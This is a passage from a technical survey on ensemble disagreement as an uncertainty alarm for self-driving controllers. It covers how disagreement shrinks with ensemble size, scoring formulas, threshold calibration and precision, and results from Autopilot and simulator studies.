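Kirsch's explanation for shrinking disagreement starts with averaging. Suppose each trained network's answer varies around a common expected answer with variance σ². The mean of M independent networks then has variance σ²/M, so the mean of a group of twelve has a twelfth of the variance of a single network. As M grows, all group means approach the common expected answer and the disagreement between groups goes to zero, even where there is no training data. The networks within each group still differ as much as before, but this can't be detected from the group means alone.

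Kirsch demonstrated this with four training points on a sine curve and ten groups of networks. As the groups grew from 1 to 64 networks, they disagreed less with each other, even between the training points, where the networks had no data. The earlier experiment with 24 Wide-ResNet-28-1 photograph classifiers showed the same pattern.

Theory partly supports Kirsch's suspicion that a single wide network averages internally too. Under certain conditions, infinitely wide networks learn the same function from every set of random starting values, so an ensemble of them would never disagree. Kirsch calls the connection speculative and allows that disagreement may shrink in ordinary wide networks for some other reason. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) treats this shrinkage as a common observation when model capacity grows.

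In Kirsch's handwritten-digit test, detection improved slightly while disagreement shrank because disagreement fell faster on the familiar digits than on the unfamiliar images, which were pictures of clothing. Widening the networks 128-fold cut the average disagreement score from 0.040 to 0.010 on digits and from 0.228 to 0.110 on clothing, so the ratio of clothing to digit scores roughly doubled. The chance that a random clothing picture scored higher than a random digit rose from 82 to 85 percent. An alarm set at a fixed score of 0.2 would have become nearly useless, but one reset for the wider networks would have worked as well as before. The result may not hold for harder images. Kirsch cites Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), who found that detection got significantly worse in wider networks trained on small colour photographs.

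If a wide network does contain an ensemble, it may be possible to separate the ensemble's members. Kirsch trained ten sets of masks for one wide digit classifier. Each set switches off a different part of the weights, and every resulting sub-network had to classify the training digits well. The ten sub-networks showed most of the disagreement found in an ensemble of ten separately trained wide networks. But their combined uncertainty was worse at detecting images of clothing than the original network's uncertainty.

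Kirsch used a simpler method for large image classifiers. Many of these networks average information from all parts of the image just before answering. Removing this step yields a separate answer for each part, and the disagreement among these answers can serve as an uncertainty score. In several ResNet-type networks, this score was somewhat better than the network's ordinary uncertainty at picking out images the network would misclassify, but the advantage shrank or disappeared after a standard correction for overconfidence. Kirsch did not test driving controllers. The left half of a road image may call for a different steering angle than the right half, so their answers could disagree for reasons unrelated to the controller's uncertainty.

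Ravanbakhsh and colleagues report more hopeful results about size from families of language models. Much like Krogh and Vedelsby, they split the average member's avoidable error into disagreement and shared error. When the models became ten times larger, disagreement fell by roughly 17 to 37 percent, depending on the family, and shared error fell by roughly 32 to 53 percent, so disagreement made up more of the remaining error. The estimate of shared error depends on how predictable text is in principle, which is uncertain. The figures are also averages over large amounts of text, so a large ensemble could still be unanimous and wrong in particular situations.

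### Paying for several members

An ensemble of five networks needs about five times the training computation, memory and processing of one. Parallel hardware can reduce the extra time. Hoel and colleagues trained their ten members in 72 hours on a desktop computer, against 36 hours for a single network. Delay matters more on the road. According to *Mimir* (Xing, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a recent driving planner called GoalFlow produces 12 plans a second. If a car ran five such planners one after another on the same processor, a complete comparison would take 0.42 seconds. At 90 km/h, the car would travel about ten metres in that time.

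Adding members brings diminishing returns. If members are independent draws from one training procedure, the variance among S of them is on average (S − 1)/S of the variance among an unlimited number. Two members give half of it, five give 80 percent and ten give 90 percent. The formula covers only the variance that the procedure can produce, so adding members does not reveal an error that they all share.

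Xing and colleagues object to the ensemble method of Filos and colleagues because deploying several models takes significantly more computation. Their own planner needs much less because it uses one model, which predicts where the car should be in four seconds and a margin of error for that point. The model learns this margin from its training examples, much as Kendall and Gal's network learned σ, so it has the same weakness with inputs unlike the training data and cannot replace a comparison between controllers.

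A common compromise is a shared trunk, in which one large network processes the sensor data and several small "heads" each turn the result into a steering angle or path. If the trunk takes 90 percent of a complete network's computation, a trunk with five heads needs 1.4 times the computation of one complete network, while five separate networks need five times. But the heads then all rely on the same processing of the sensor data, which is where independence matters most. If the trunk never learned to represent cones and produces the same internal description of the road with and without them, each head gives the same answer as on an open road, so the cones cannot change how much the heads disagree.

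Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured what sharing costs in small language models. They trained a model for part of the way, then made copies that continued separately, each updating all its parameters on the remaining data in a different order. If the copies share a fraction s of their training, the share of disagreement they lose, compared with fully separate models, is about

0.857 × s^0.445

Branching controllers from a shared run halfway through training loses 63 percent of their disagreement. With five controllers, it reduces total training from five full runs to three, which is a poor tradeoff if the engineer wants disagreement. Branching after a tenth of training reduces the total by only 8 percent and still loses about 31 percent of the disagreement.

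Small adapters on a common frozen network, which are closer to a shared trunk, lost much more disagreement. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues added adapters to a model that had completed 62.5 percent of its training, disagreement was a quarter to half of that between full copies from the same point. Combined with the formula, this means the adapters kept about 8 to 15 percent of the disagreement between separate models. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note that Mühlematter and colleagues (2026) reported favourable diversity for adapters in classification, but that study compared them with other ensembles built on a shared network, not with separately pretrained ones.

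These results are relevant to driving controllers that start from one pretrained vision or language model, since such controllers may share most of their training. If the members separate with a tenth of the training left, the formula, extended beyond the measured range, predicts a loss of about 82 percent. Driving controllers could keep more independence than this, because the language models continued training on the same kind of text after branching, whereas a vision model that learns to steer takes on a new task. Using different recordings or sensors could also make the controllers differ more.

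A team with access to the controllers' parameters can check directly for a shared training history, because models that split later in training had more strongly correlated weights. Results from photograph classifiers suggest that controllers should stay more independent if they start from models pretrained on different data, provided the pretraining datasets don't consist largely of the same web images.

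## Measuring disagreement and setting the alarm threshold

At every moment, the car has to reduce the ensemble's outputs to a single disagreement score and compare it with a threshold. The same set of planned paths can score high under one formula and low under another. The threshold determines how many failures the alarm misses and how many false alarms it raises.

### Differences in steering, speed and path

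For steering, the usual score is the variance, which is the average of (vᵢ − m)², where vᵢ is each member's angle and m is the mean angle. The same formula works for speed. Variance is in squared units, so engineers often take its square root, the standard deviation. With two members, the standard deviation is half the difference between them, so the four-degree difference at the roadworks gives a standard deviation of two degrees. To combine steering and speed in one score, an engineer has to decide how many degrees count as much as one metre per second.

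Planned paths contain more information, since two controllers may steer alike now but intend to separate two seconds later. Filos and colleagues use two formulas to compare a plan with the path an expert took, and the same formulas can compare the plans of two members. If one member plans to be at points a₁ to a_T and the other at b₁ to b_T at the same T moments, then

average distance = (|a₁ − b₁| + … + |a_T − b_T|) / T

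final distance = |a_T − b_T|

With more than two members, an engineer can average over all pairs.

These distances mix disagreement about where to drive with disagreement about when. Suppose two plans follow the same lane for three seconds, one at 15 metres per second and the other at 12. They end 45 and 36 metres ahead, nine metres apart. A nine-metre gap to the side would put one of them off the road. Measuring the gap along the lane separately from the gap across it distinguishes the two kinds of disagreement.

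The far ends of plans can also differ for reasons unrelated to the scene. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a planner that receives only the next point on its route. Its plans varied widely from side to side beyond that point because it had no instruction about where to go next. Scoring only the near part of each path avoids these false alarms but detects real disagreement later.

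For a proposed path y in scene x, Filos and colleagues' own disagreement score is

u(y) = variance over the members of log q(y | x; θₖ)

where q is the probability that member k, with parameters θₖ, gives the path. The log probability of a path is a sum with one term for each point. If two members differ by the same amount at every point, doubling the number of points doubles the gap between their scores and quadruples the variance. Each member's confidence matters as well. In these networks every point has a normal distribution around the position the member expects. In one dimension, a point one metre from that position scores 2 below the maximum if the standard deviation is 0.5 metres, but 12.5 below it if the standard deviation is 0.2 metres. A threshold for this measure is therefore valid only for one set of members and one length of plan. The measure is also unavailable for a closed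 system such as Autopilot, which does not score other controllers' plans.

Some members predict a probability distribution over outcomes. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares members' distributions of future reward using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The disagreement score is the mean of this distance over all pairs of members. Applied to steering, this score can reveal disagreement that the variance of the members' means would miss. If one member is certain of steering straight and another gives equal chances to four degrees left and four degrees right, both have a mean of zero, but the Wasserstein distance between them is four degrees.

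### Separating disagreement from predicted noise

When members also predict their own noise, the total variance is the average predicted noise plus the variance of the members' means, which measures their disagreement. Huang, Wu and Lv (2021), in *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning with Imitative Expert Priors for Autonomous Driving*, calculate this total for networks that imitate a human driver and use it to decide how closely a second learner should follow the imitated driver. Keeping the two terms separate is useful for an alarm. For example, one scene may have predicted noise of 9 and disagreement of 2, while another has noise of 2 and disagreement of 9. The totals are equal, but only the second scene suggests that more recordings would help. One reason to keep the noise term is that total uncertainty found more errors than disagreement alone in Bernardino and Aparicio's simulations.

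The division between predicted noise and disagreement also depends on the form of prediction the members can make. Suppose half the recorded drivers steered four degrees left around an obstacle and half steered four degrees right. A network that can predict only one mean and one variance fits these recordings best with a mean of 0 and a variance of 16. If every member learns this, the predicted noise is 16 and the disagreement is 0. A more flexible network can learn both options from the same recordings and output the more likely one. When the two are nearly tied, random starting values may decide which side each member outputs. If confident members split evenly, the disagreement is 16 and the predicted noise is close to 0.

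### Two safe ways around an obstacle

Suppose that four members approach the stalled van from the earlier example. The van is two metres wide and the car 1.8 metres. Two members plan to pass with the car's centre 2.4 and 2.6 metres to the left of the van's centre, and the other two plan the same distances to the right. Every path clears the van by at least half a metre. Counting left as positive, the mean position is 0 and the variance is

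(2.4² + 2.6² + 2.4² + 2.6²) / 4 = 6.26 square metres

The variance is large, and the mean path again leads into the van. Guan and colleagues warn of the same averaging in training, when a network has to fit one path to recordings that contain several valid ones. Averaging speeds causes a similar problem. If two members wait at a junction and two cross at eight metres per second, the mean speed of four metres per second takes the car slowly into the traffic.

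Clustering the paths shows that the members on each side agree closely on how to pass the van, and that the two groups differ only in the side they chose. Each member is only 0.1 metres from its group's mean, so the variance within each group is 0.01. The remaining 6.25 comes from the distance between the groups. The overall variance can't show this. Four members heading for positions 1.1 and 3.4 metres from the van's centre on each side would have a similar variance of 6.4, but two of them would hit the van.

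*Centaur* (2025) uses clustering to compute an uncertainty score for a single planner that rates thousands of candidate paths. The score is an entropy, the sum of −p log₂ p over all options, where p is the probability of each option. It is zero when one option has all the probability. Entropy over the individual paths would be misleading because many of them are nearly identical. If a planner spread its probability evenly over 100 almost equal straight paths, the entropy would be 6.6 bits, even though all the paths go straight. *Centaur* therefore assigns each path to the nearest of five reference paths for different driving directions, adds up the ratings in each group and calculates the entropy of the five totals, which is zero in this example.

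An engineer could treat the four members' choices at the van in the same way. An even split between left and right gives one bit of entropy, out of a maximum of 2.3 for five directions, so the disagreement is still visible after clustering. Whether it should trigger an alarm depends on whether the car will commit to one side. The groups also need to reflect speed, or a plan to stop behind the van could be grouped with a plan to drive into it. The ensemble-diffusion paper found that variance missed detail in its planner's predicted speeds, and suggests that entropy may capture more of it.

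Disagreement can also be measured by having all four members score the same plan, such as the path that passes 2.5 metres to the left. If every member learned from recordings that passing on either side is normal, their log scores might be −3.1, −3.0, −2.9 and −3.0. The variance is then 0.005, which does not trigger the alarm. If two members' recordings showed drivers passing only on the right, the scores might be −3, −3, −12 and −12. The variance is then about 20, which triggers the alarm even though the path is safe. If all four members give −12, the variance is zero, even though the scores mean the plan is unlike anything an expert would do. An alarm that uses this variance should therefore also check the average score.

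### Adjusting for speed and time

The same steering difference matters more at higher speeds. If two controllers' directions of travel differ by four degrees, their paths separate sideways at 0.7 metres per second when the car drives at 10 metres per second, and at 2.1 when it drives at 30. Multiplying the difference by the speed accounts for this. Adding up the products over several moments, with left as positive and right as negative, also accounts for whether the difference persists in one direction. A controller that wavers two degrees to either side of the other stays close to its path, but one that steers two degrees further left throughout moves steadily away from it.

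Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, tested both adjustments as measures of a network's error against recorded steering. They trained 45 networks and compared each measure with how often the networks reached their destinations in a simulated town. The strength of the correlation was 0.39 for squared error and 0.61 for absolute error, and neither adjustment improved it. Their expert drove at a constant 35 km/h on straight roads, so speed had little chance to affect the results. A cruder measure, which only counted how often the network and the expert fell into different categories of left, straight and right, did slightly better, at 0.65. All these measures average error against an expert over whole datasets, so the results don't settle which score is best for an alarm, but they are a reason to try absolute differences and categories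 alongside the variance.

Fridman and colleagues compare Autopilot's steering angle with that of their own network. They limit both angles to between −10 and 10 degrees, divide them by ten, and add up the differences over one second, or 30 video frames. The alarm goes off when the total exceeds 10, which takes an average difference of more than 3.3 degrees. A steady difference of four degrees adds 0.4 per frame and exceeds the threshold at the 26th frame, after almost 0.9 seconds. A difference of 20 degrees, the largest the rule can register, takes only six frames, or 0.2 seconds. Processing the images and updating the driver's screen took up to another 0.2 seconds in their test car. Because of the limit on the angles, controllers that steer 12 and 30 degrees in a sharp bend both count as steering 10, so the rule registers no disagreement.

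A moving average has a similar delay. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) presents SelfOracle, a monitor that scores each camera image by how badly a separate network reconstructs it, then replaces each score with the average of the last k. SelfOracle is not an ensemble, but the same averaging works for disagreement. Suppose k is 10, the camera takes ten images a second, the score is normally 1 and the threshold is 5. One bad image would need a score above 41 to set off the alarm. If the score jumps to 9 and stays there, the average passes 5 at the sixth image, half a second later than an alarm without smoothing. At 30 miles per hour, the car travels almost seven metres in that time.

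Grewal and colleagues instead take the highest score in each one-second window, because averages had given less promising results in earlier work. The maximum responds to short peaks, but it also lets a single bad image cause an alarm. The threshold therefore has to be set using window maxima too. If each of the 15 images in a window had an independent one percent chance of exceeding a threshold, 14 percent of windows would contain at least one that did. The real figure is lower because consecutive images are similar.

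Alarms can also flicker when the score hovers near the threshold. *Uncertainty-Aware Decision Transformer for Stochastic Driving Environments* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2023) addresses the same problem in dividing recorded drives into certain and uncertain stretches. It ends an uncertain stretch only after several consecutive moments below the threshold. An alarm with this rule starts just as promptly but ends later.

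### Setting a threshold from normal driving

Failures are rare, so engineers commonly set the threshold from drives in which nothing went wrong. They record the disagreement score for each window of driving and sort the scores. With 999 windows, a threshold at the tenth-highest score should produce false alarms in about one percent of new normal windows, because a new normal window is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking.

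This method needs a lot of data for strict thresholds. A false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 requires about 100,000 one-second windows, or 28 hours of driving, before even one score is expected to lie above the threshold. Fitting a curve to the scores allows engineers to extrapolate. SelfOracle uses the gamma distribution, whose density for a positive score x is

f(x) = β^α x^(α−1) e^(−βx) / Γ(α)

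where α sets the shape, β sets the scale and Γ(α) makes the total probability one. The threshold for a false-alarm rate ε is the score that a proportion 1 − ε of the fitted distribution lies below. On one dataset the fit gave α = 15 and β = 392, which implies a mean score of 0.038. For a false-alarm rate of one percent, the threshold is then about 0.065, or 1.7 times the mean.

SelfOracle uses a gamma distribution because a sum of squared, normally distributed errors roughly follows one. Variance is also an average of squares, so a gamma distribution is a reasonable choice for ensembles, and Grewal and colleagues use one too. But ensemble members disagree more on some normal roads than on others, and a mixture of easy and hard roads can produce more extreme scores than a single gamma curve predicts. The risk of underestimating extreme scores is greatest at strict settings, where the threshold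 may lie beyond every recorded score.

The false-alarm rate is easier to choose when converted into time. At a rate of five percent, 180 of the 3,600 one-second windows in an hour of normal driving set off the alarm. One percent gives 36 an hour, and one in 100,000 gives one about every 28 hours. Grewal and colleagues tried five settings spanning this range.

Finally, the engineers check the threshold on separate drives. Images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so splitting them at random would put near-copies of the same moment in both the data used to set the threshold and the data used to check it. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) keep all images of a scene in the same set and fix every threshold using only training data before they look at the validation results.

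The check should include conditions that the normal drives lacked. With a target false-alarm rate of five percent, the best-performing version of SelfOracle gave false alarms in 4.6 percent of windows in normal simulated drives. In darkness, rain, snow and fog, it gave them in 11.9 percent of windows that did not precede a failure. With a target of one percent, the rates were 0.2 and 5.2 percent. Some of the extra alarms are defensible because the conditions were unfamiliar, but a driver would still receive far more alarms than intended.

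### What conformal calibration guarantees

A threshold set from normal driving controls false alarms but not the number of missed failures. Filos and colleagues propose choosing the threshold to match a set rate of misses, which requires recorded failures. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) prove how few recorded failures are enough. They use conformal prediction, a statistical method that derives guarantees from rankings.

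Suppose engineers rank 39 recorded failures by the disagreement just before each one and set the alarm threshold at the second-lowest score. If the old failures and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, the next failure is equally likely to take any of the 40 places in the enlarged ranking. The alarm misses it only if it takes one of the two lowest places, so the chance of a miss is 2/40, or five percent. The scores need not follow any particular distribution.

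With 19 failures, a threshold at the lowest score gives a miss rate of 1/20, or five percent. With fewer failures, an alarm can guarantee that rate only if it also goes off at random or all the time. Luo and colleagues show that for T recorded failures and a miss rate of ε, an alarm based on ranking the scores must have a false-alarm rate of at least 1 − (1 + T)ε. With nine failures and a five percent target, the alarm must go off in at least half of all safe situations. They recommend recording somewhat more failures than the minimum, about 30 for a five percent target.

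With a standard statistical bound, engineers would need about 60 failures, all of them detected, to show with 95 percent confidence that a fixed alarm misses at most five percent of failures. The conformal guarantee requires fewer failures because it is weaker. Its five percent limit applies to the average over all the sets of failures the engineers might have collected, so an unlucky set can give a threshold that misses more.

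Misses may also cluster. An alarm that misses five percent of failures overall could miss every failure in one snowstorm. Luo and colleagues argue that this matters little to individual drivers, who rarely experience more than one collision, but more to a company with a large fleet. They found that misses were not strongly correlated in two real driving datasets. However, their alarm used the predicted distance to other road users, and an alarm based on disagreement may behave differently when a whole fleet runs the same controllers.

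The guarantee holds for any score, even a useless one, but a poor score causes more false alarms. If all the members made the same mistake in one out of ten recorded failures, their disagreement before those failures would be close to zero. Missing only five percent of failures would then require a threshold close to zero, and the alarm would go off on almost any road. In that case, disagreement alone cannot meet the target without these false alarms.

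Distribution shift breaks the guarantee because new failures no longer resemble the recorded ones. Suppose the 39 failures all happened on dry roads and the threshold is 5. On ice, the controllers might fail with a disagreement of only 2. Khan and Šiljak's robot experiment showed a similar pattern, with disagreement falling as error rose. The alarm could then miss nearly every failure on ice, and no one could tell from the calculation. Retraining a controller has a similar effect, since the new version may fail in different places and with different scores.

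Luo and colleagues answer that engineers can collect new examples after a shift, because the method needs so few. Most of their experiments used about 50 unsafe situations. This works for a planned change, such as a move to a new city, if simulation or test drivers can supply realistic failures, but not in the first hours of an unexpected change. Collecting failures also gets harder once the alarm is in use, because a driver who takes over in time prevents the failure that would have confirmed the warning.

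### Why most alarms can be false

Even an alarm with low error rates is usually wrong if failures are rare. Suppose two percent of one-second windows precede a failure, and the alarm misses 9.6 percent of those and goes off in 9.6 percent of the others. The figure of 9.6 percent is the average error rate that Fridman and colleagues measured on evenly sampled windows. Out of 10,000 windows:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
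|---|---|---|---|
| A failure follows | 181 | 19 | 200 |
| No failure follows | 941 | 8,859 | 9,800 |

Only 181 of the 1,122 alarms are correct, which is a precision of 16 percent. Recall, the share of failures with an alarm before them, is still 90.4 percent. If p is the share of windows that precede a failure, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = rp / [rp + f(1 − p)]

The alarm has a precision of 90.4 percent when half the windows precede a failure, but below one percent when only one window in a thousand does.

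An hour of driving in the two percent case contains about 340 windows with a false alarm, or one every eleven seconds on average. Many of these windows would be adjacent and reach the driver as one long warning. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 9.6 to 1.8 percent for half of the alarms to be correct at the same recall. Raising the threshold lowers the false-alarm rate but also lowers recall.

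In SelfOracle's simulated drives with darkness and bad weather, 526 of 9,175 windows (5.7 percent) preceded a failure. At the five percent setting, the alarm caught 77 percent of these windows with a precision of 28 percent. Failures are presumably much rarer on real roads, so the same recall and false-alarm rate would give lower precision there.

Precision also depends on how failure is defined. Advani and colleagues monitored a network that maps lanes from camera images. When they counted an average error above 0.3 metres as a failure, the network failed on 80.4 percent of the images. Raising the limit to 0.75 metres reduced that to 13.8 percent. Random alarms would therefore have had a precision of about 80 percent with the first limit and 14 percent with the second. For this reason, Advani and colleagues compare precision with the failure rate.

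Some researchers choose thresholds by a single figure that combines precision and recall. Grewal and colleagues use the F₃ score, which gives recall much more weight:

F₃ = 10 × precision × recall / (9 × precision + recall)

The alarm in the table has an F₃ score of 0.62, although five out of six of its warnings are false. An alarm with a precision of 90.4 percent that caught only half the failures would score lower, at 0.52. This ranking makes sense if a false alarm only slows the car slightly, but not if it causes an emergency stop on a motorway.

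## Testing whether disagreement predicts failure

Disagreement is a useful alarm only if it rises early enough before a failure for someone to act and stays low the rest of the time. Researchers have tested this on recorded highway drives, where a failure usually means the driver took over, and in simulators, where the car can leave the road or crash. Their results range from near-perfect warnings to little better than guessing, partly because the researchers counted failures and false alarms differently.

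### Tesla Autopilot and a second network

Fridman and colleagues trained a second network to reproduce Autopilot's steering angle, using 420 hours of recordings, about 45 million video frames, from 16 Teslas with the first version of Autopilot steering. Most of the driving was nearly straight, which would have taught the network to favour small angles, so they selected similar numbers of frames from each one-degree range between −10 and 10 degrees. This left about 100,000 frames for training. The network was most accurate, among the five forms of input they tried, when it received the changes between frames over the past second instead of a still image.

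The recordings contained 6,500 takeovers, in which either the driver took control or Autopilot gave it back. Fridman and colleagues labelled the time from five seconds before each takeover to one second after it as a takeover period. They drew one-second windows evenly from the takeover periods and the rest of the driving, and checked whether the summed steering difference exceeded the alarm threshold. At a threshold of 10 (an average gap of about 3.3 degrees), the mean of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate was 9.6 percent, and no other threshold gave a lower figure.

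The study's headline result of 90.4 percent is 100 percent minus the 9.6 percent error rate. Fridman and colleagues describe it in their abstract as the share of takeovers predicted, among those that annotators had labelled as challenging, but in the body of the paper as the accuracy on one-second windows. Precision over all the recorded driving would be much lower, because takeover periods made up half of the test sample but only about 11 of the 420 recorded hours. With both error rates at 9.6 percent, precision would be about 20 percent, so about four out of five windows with an alarm would be false alarms. The 9.6 percent is probably also a little optimistic, because they chose the threshold that did best on the same windows.

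One sixth of each takeover period comes after the takeover, when there is nothing left to predict. The windows from that part may also be the easiest to classify. When Fridman and colleagues later installed the system in a car, they took Autopilot's steering from the car's current steering angle, which the driver controls after a takeover. If the recordings have the same limitation, the network's steering in some windows is compared with that of a driver who is already correcting the car. Separate results for each second before the takeover would show how much warning a driver gets.

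Takeovers are also an imperfect stand-in for danger. A driver may take over to leave the motorway, to give a cyclist more room, or out of unease about a manoeuvre that Autopilot would have completed safely, and all of these count as failures in the test. If Autopilot drifts towards a barrier and recovers before the driver notices, that counts as normal driving. Fridman and colleagues assume that the driver handled the scene better in every takeover, which is reasonable for collecting difficult scenes but does not show how many crashes the alarm would prevent. Missing lane markings might make a nervous driver take over and make the second network inaccurate while Autopilot steers correctly, and this would count as a successful prediction.

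The second network is not fully independent either, because it learned from Autopilot's driving. A perfect copy of Autopilot would never disagree with it. Disagreement arises where the network fails to reproduce Autopilot's steering, so it mainly shows that the scene, or Autopilot's response to it, is unusual. If Autopilot regularly followed old paint through roadworks, the network would learn to do the same, because its training treats the recorded steering as correct. The two systems still differ more than copies of one network trained from different starting points, because the second network has its own camera and a different design, but they differ less than two systems that learned from different drivers.

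With photographs, the correct labels show which answers were wrong. In the test described in the first section, ResNet-50 and VGG-16 gave the same wrong answer on 10.7 percent of the images. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only about 7.3 percent, and their wrong answers would often have differed.

If people corrected every disagreement, ResNet-50's error rate would fall from 25.2 to 10.7 percent. Fridman and colleagues calculated that checking the same number of images at random, almost a quarter of the total, would reduce it only to 19.3 percent. Using disagreement to choose the images therefore accounts for 8.6 of the 14.5 points of improvement, and the rest comes from having people check that many images. Precision, the share of disagreements in which ResNet-50 was wrong, depended on how strictly they defined an error. Its first choice was wrong in 62.4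 percent of the disagreements, but the right label was missing from its five best guesses in only 22.2 percent. Precision would also depend on the definition of an error in driving, wherever several manoeuvres are acceptable.

Finally, Fridman and colleagues drove the equipped Tesla in evening rush-hour traffic. They report that the system appeared to work reliably and warned the driver of difficult situations several times, but they give no count of missed failures or false alarms.

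### Simulated cars leaving the road

Researchers can let a car fail in a simulator without hurting anyone, so they don't have to infer danger from a driver's reaction. Grewal and colleagues tested ensembles on 265 failures in which a car left a simulated track. They trained the ensemble members on more than 32,000 images of driving in sunshine and kept only networks that could complete several laps without an error. The failures came from three sets of drives. The first had darkness or extreme weather, such as snow at night, and the second had milder rain, fog or snow. The third took place in sunshine but used deliberately flawed steering networks, such as inadequately trained ones.

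The drives came from earlier research in which another version of DAVE-2 had steered, so the ensemble members only received the camera images. In the third set, the driving network had a flaw that the members did not share. They presumably disagreed because that network had steered the car into positions that were rare in their training data. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to monitor a controller without access to its internal workings.

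The table gives precision and then recall, in percent, for ensembles of three sizes.

| Drives | Time before failure | 5 members | 10 members | 50 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather or darkness | 1 second | 42 / 100 | 42 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| | 3 seconds | 43 / 100 | 43 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Moderate weather | 1 second | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| | 3 seconds | 72 / 70 | 89 / 79 | 72 / 70 |
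| Flawed steering networks | 1 second | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| | 3 seconds | 100 / 81 | 100 / 87 | 94 / 81 |

Every ensemble detected all failures one second in advance and at least 96 percent of them two seconds in advance. Three seconds in advance, when a car driving at 30 miles per hour is about 40 metres from the point of failure, the ensembles missed between 13 and 30 percent of failures outside the extreme conditions. Ensembles with fifty members detected no more failures that far ahead than ensembles with five. Grewal and colleagues cite earlier work in the same simulator which suggests that three seconds is enough to prevent a failure.

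Grewal and colleagues write in their summary that ensembles detected most failures "without any false alarms", even with relatively few members. The table supports this claim for the 50-member ensemble in extreme conditions and for all three sizes in the other conditions at one second, but contradicts it for small ensembles in extreme conditions. With 42 percent precision and perfect recall, an alarm gives 138 false warnings for every 100 failures it detects.

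The meaning of even the perfect scores depends on which drives Grewal and colleagues used to count false alarms. They write in one passage that they used normal, sunny drives, and in another that they measured precision in the unusual conditions. If they used sunny drives, a precision of 100 percent does not show how often the alarm would go off in snow while the car stays safely on the road. They also tried five threshold settings and reported each method at its best one, which favours every method to some extent.

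The ensembles did better than the alternatives under these conditions. Averaged over all drives and warning times, the five-member ensemble had 78 percent precision and 94 percent recall. SelfOracle, which measures how badly a network reconstructs the camera image, had 60 percent precision and 79 percent recall. ThirdEye, which examines the image regions that most influence the steering network, had 24 percent precision and 88 percent recall. The best dropout version had 37 percent precision and 92 percent recall, so it detected nearly as many failures as the ensemble but raised many more false alarms.

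Small ensembles also ran faster than dropout. On a desktop processor, five members took 2.5 milliseconds per image and 50 took 17.7, while dropout took 13.6 for 32 passes and 46.9 for 128. All 50 members needed 1.37 gigabytes of memory, compared with 27.6 for SelfOracle. These times and memory requirements depend on the small size of DAVE-2, at 4.7 megabytes per copy, so they don't carry over to modern planners that process several cameras and predict other traffic. The failure predictions may not carry over either, because the simulated cars only had to stay on an otherwise empty track.

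### Many answers from one network

Dropout avoids the need to train several controllers, and Michelmore and colleagues tested it in the same simulator at about 15 miles per hour. For each of 200 images, they drew a straight line from the car at the predicted steering angle, as long as the distance the car would travel in about three seconds, and marked the steering as unsafe if the line left the road. They then calculated the AUC, the probability that a random unsafe image has a higher uncertainty score than a random safe one. The variance of the steering angles had an AUC of only 0.64, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

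A second network, which chose among 200 steering intervals of a quarter of a degree, did better, with an AUC of 0.77 for its best uncertainty score, mutual information. This score is the entropy of the averaged probabilities minus the average entropy of the separate passes. It is high when each pass puts most of its probability on one angle but the angles differ between passes, and low when all the passes spread their probability over the same angles. The result does not prove that mutual information is a better measure than variance, because the two networks also drove differently. On average, the first crashed about twice per lap and the second at most once.

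Mutual information detected 73 percent of crashes three seconds ahead, but it also gave false alarms in 28 percent of normal moments. For the first five crashes, it first passed the threshold 3.5 to 7.5 seconds beforehand. With so many false alarms, some of those early warnings could be coincidence.

Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, used the warnings to control the car. The car started 40 metres from a stationary vehicle. Instead of using dropout, its controller drew many sets of weights from a learned normal distribution. A monitor measured the share of draws that produced steering close to the chosen value. If that share fell below 70 percent, the car slowed down and alerted the operator. If it fell below 60 percent, the car braked and asked the operator to take over. The car also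 slowed down when mutual information was high.

In unfamiliar conditions, the share of runs without a collision rose from 0 to 90 percent, give or take five points. In the familiar version of the scene, the car was safe in every run and never stopped to ask for help. The experiment shows that a warning can come in time to prevent a collision, but not that the same thresholds would work elsewhere, since the researchers recommend setting them after watching how uncertainty changes as the car approaches the particular obstacle.

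In *Spatial Uncertainty Sampling for End to End Control* (2018), Amini, Soleimany and colleagues applied dropout to more than seven hours of real-road driving in a Toyota Prius. They switched off whole groups of related image features instead of single units. The steering output varied more in sharper turns, for which they had fewer examples. This fits the idea that variance reveals missing knowledge, but a measure of road curvature alone would have shown much the same pattern. They also did not test whether high variance preceded failures.

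### A simulated truck in unfamiliar traffic

Hoel and colleagues tested whether disagreement among controllers trained by reinforcement learning could prevent specific crashes. In familiar highway traffic, the standard deviation of the ten ensemble members' reward estimates was about 1 percent of the mean, so they set the threshold at 2 percent. The truck could not choose an action whose estimates varied by more than that, and it braked hard if no action was left.

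In one test, a vehicle had stopped 300 metres ahead in the truck's lane, and slower traffic blocked the next lane. Training had included no stationary vehicles. A single network braked too late and hit the stopped vehicle. The ensemble's average estimate also favoured keeping the same speed at first, but the members' disagreement exceeded the threshold as soon as the stopped vehicle came within the 200-metre sensor range. The truck was travelling at 25 metres per second and could brake at 4 metres per second squared, so it needed only about 78 metres to stop.

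In another test, a car approached from behind in the next lane at 55 metres per second. The fastest cars in training had driven at about 35. The single network changed lanes and caused a collision. The ensemble's estimates also favoured changing lanes, but the disagreement about that action was above 2.5 percent, compared with about 1.5 percent for staying in the lane and braking gently. With the ensemble, the truck waited until the car had passed. A threshold of 3 percent would have allowed the collision, while a threshold of 1 percent would have ruled out even the safe action. Each test covered only one situation, so the two do not provide a failure rate or a false-alarm rate.

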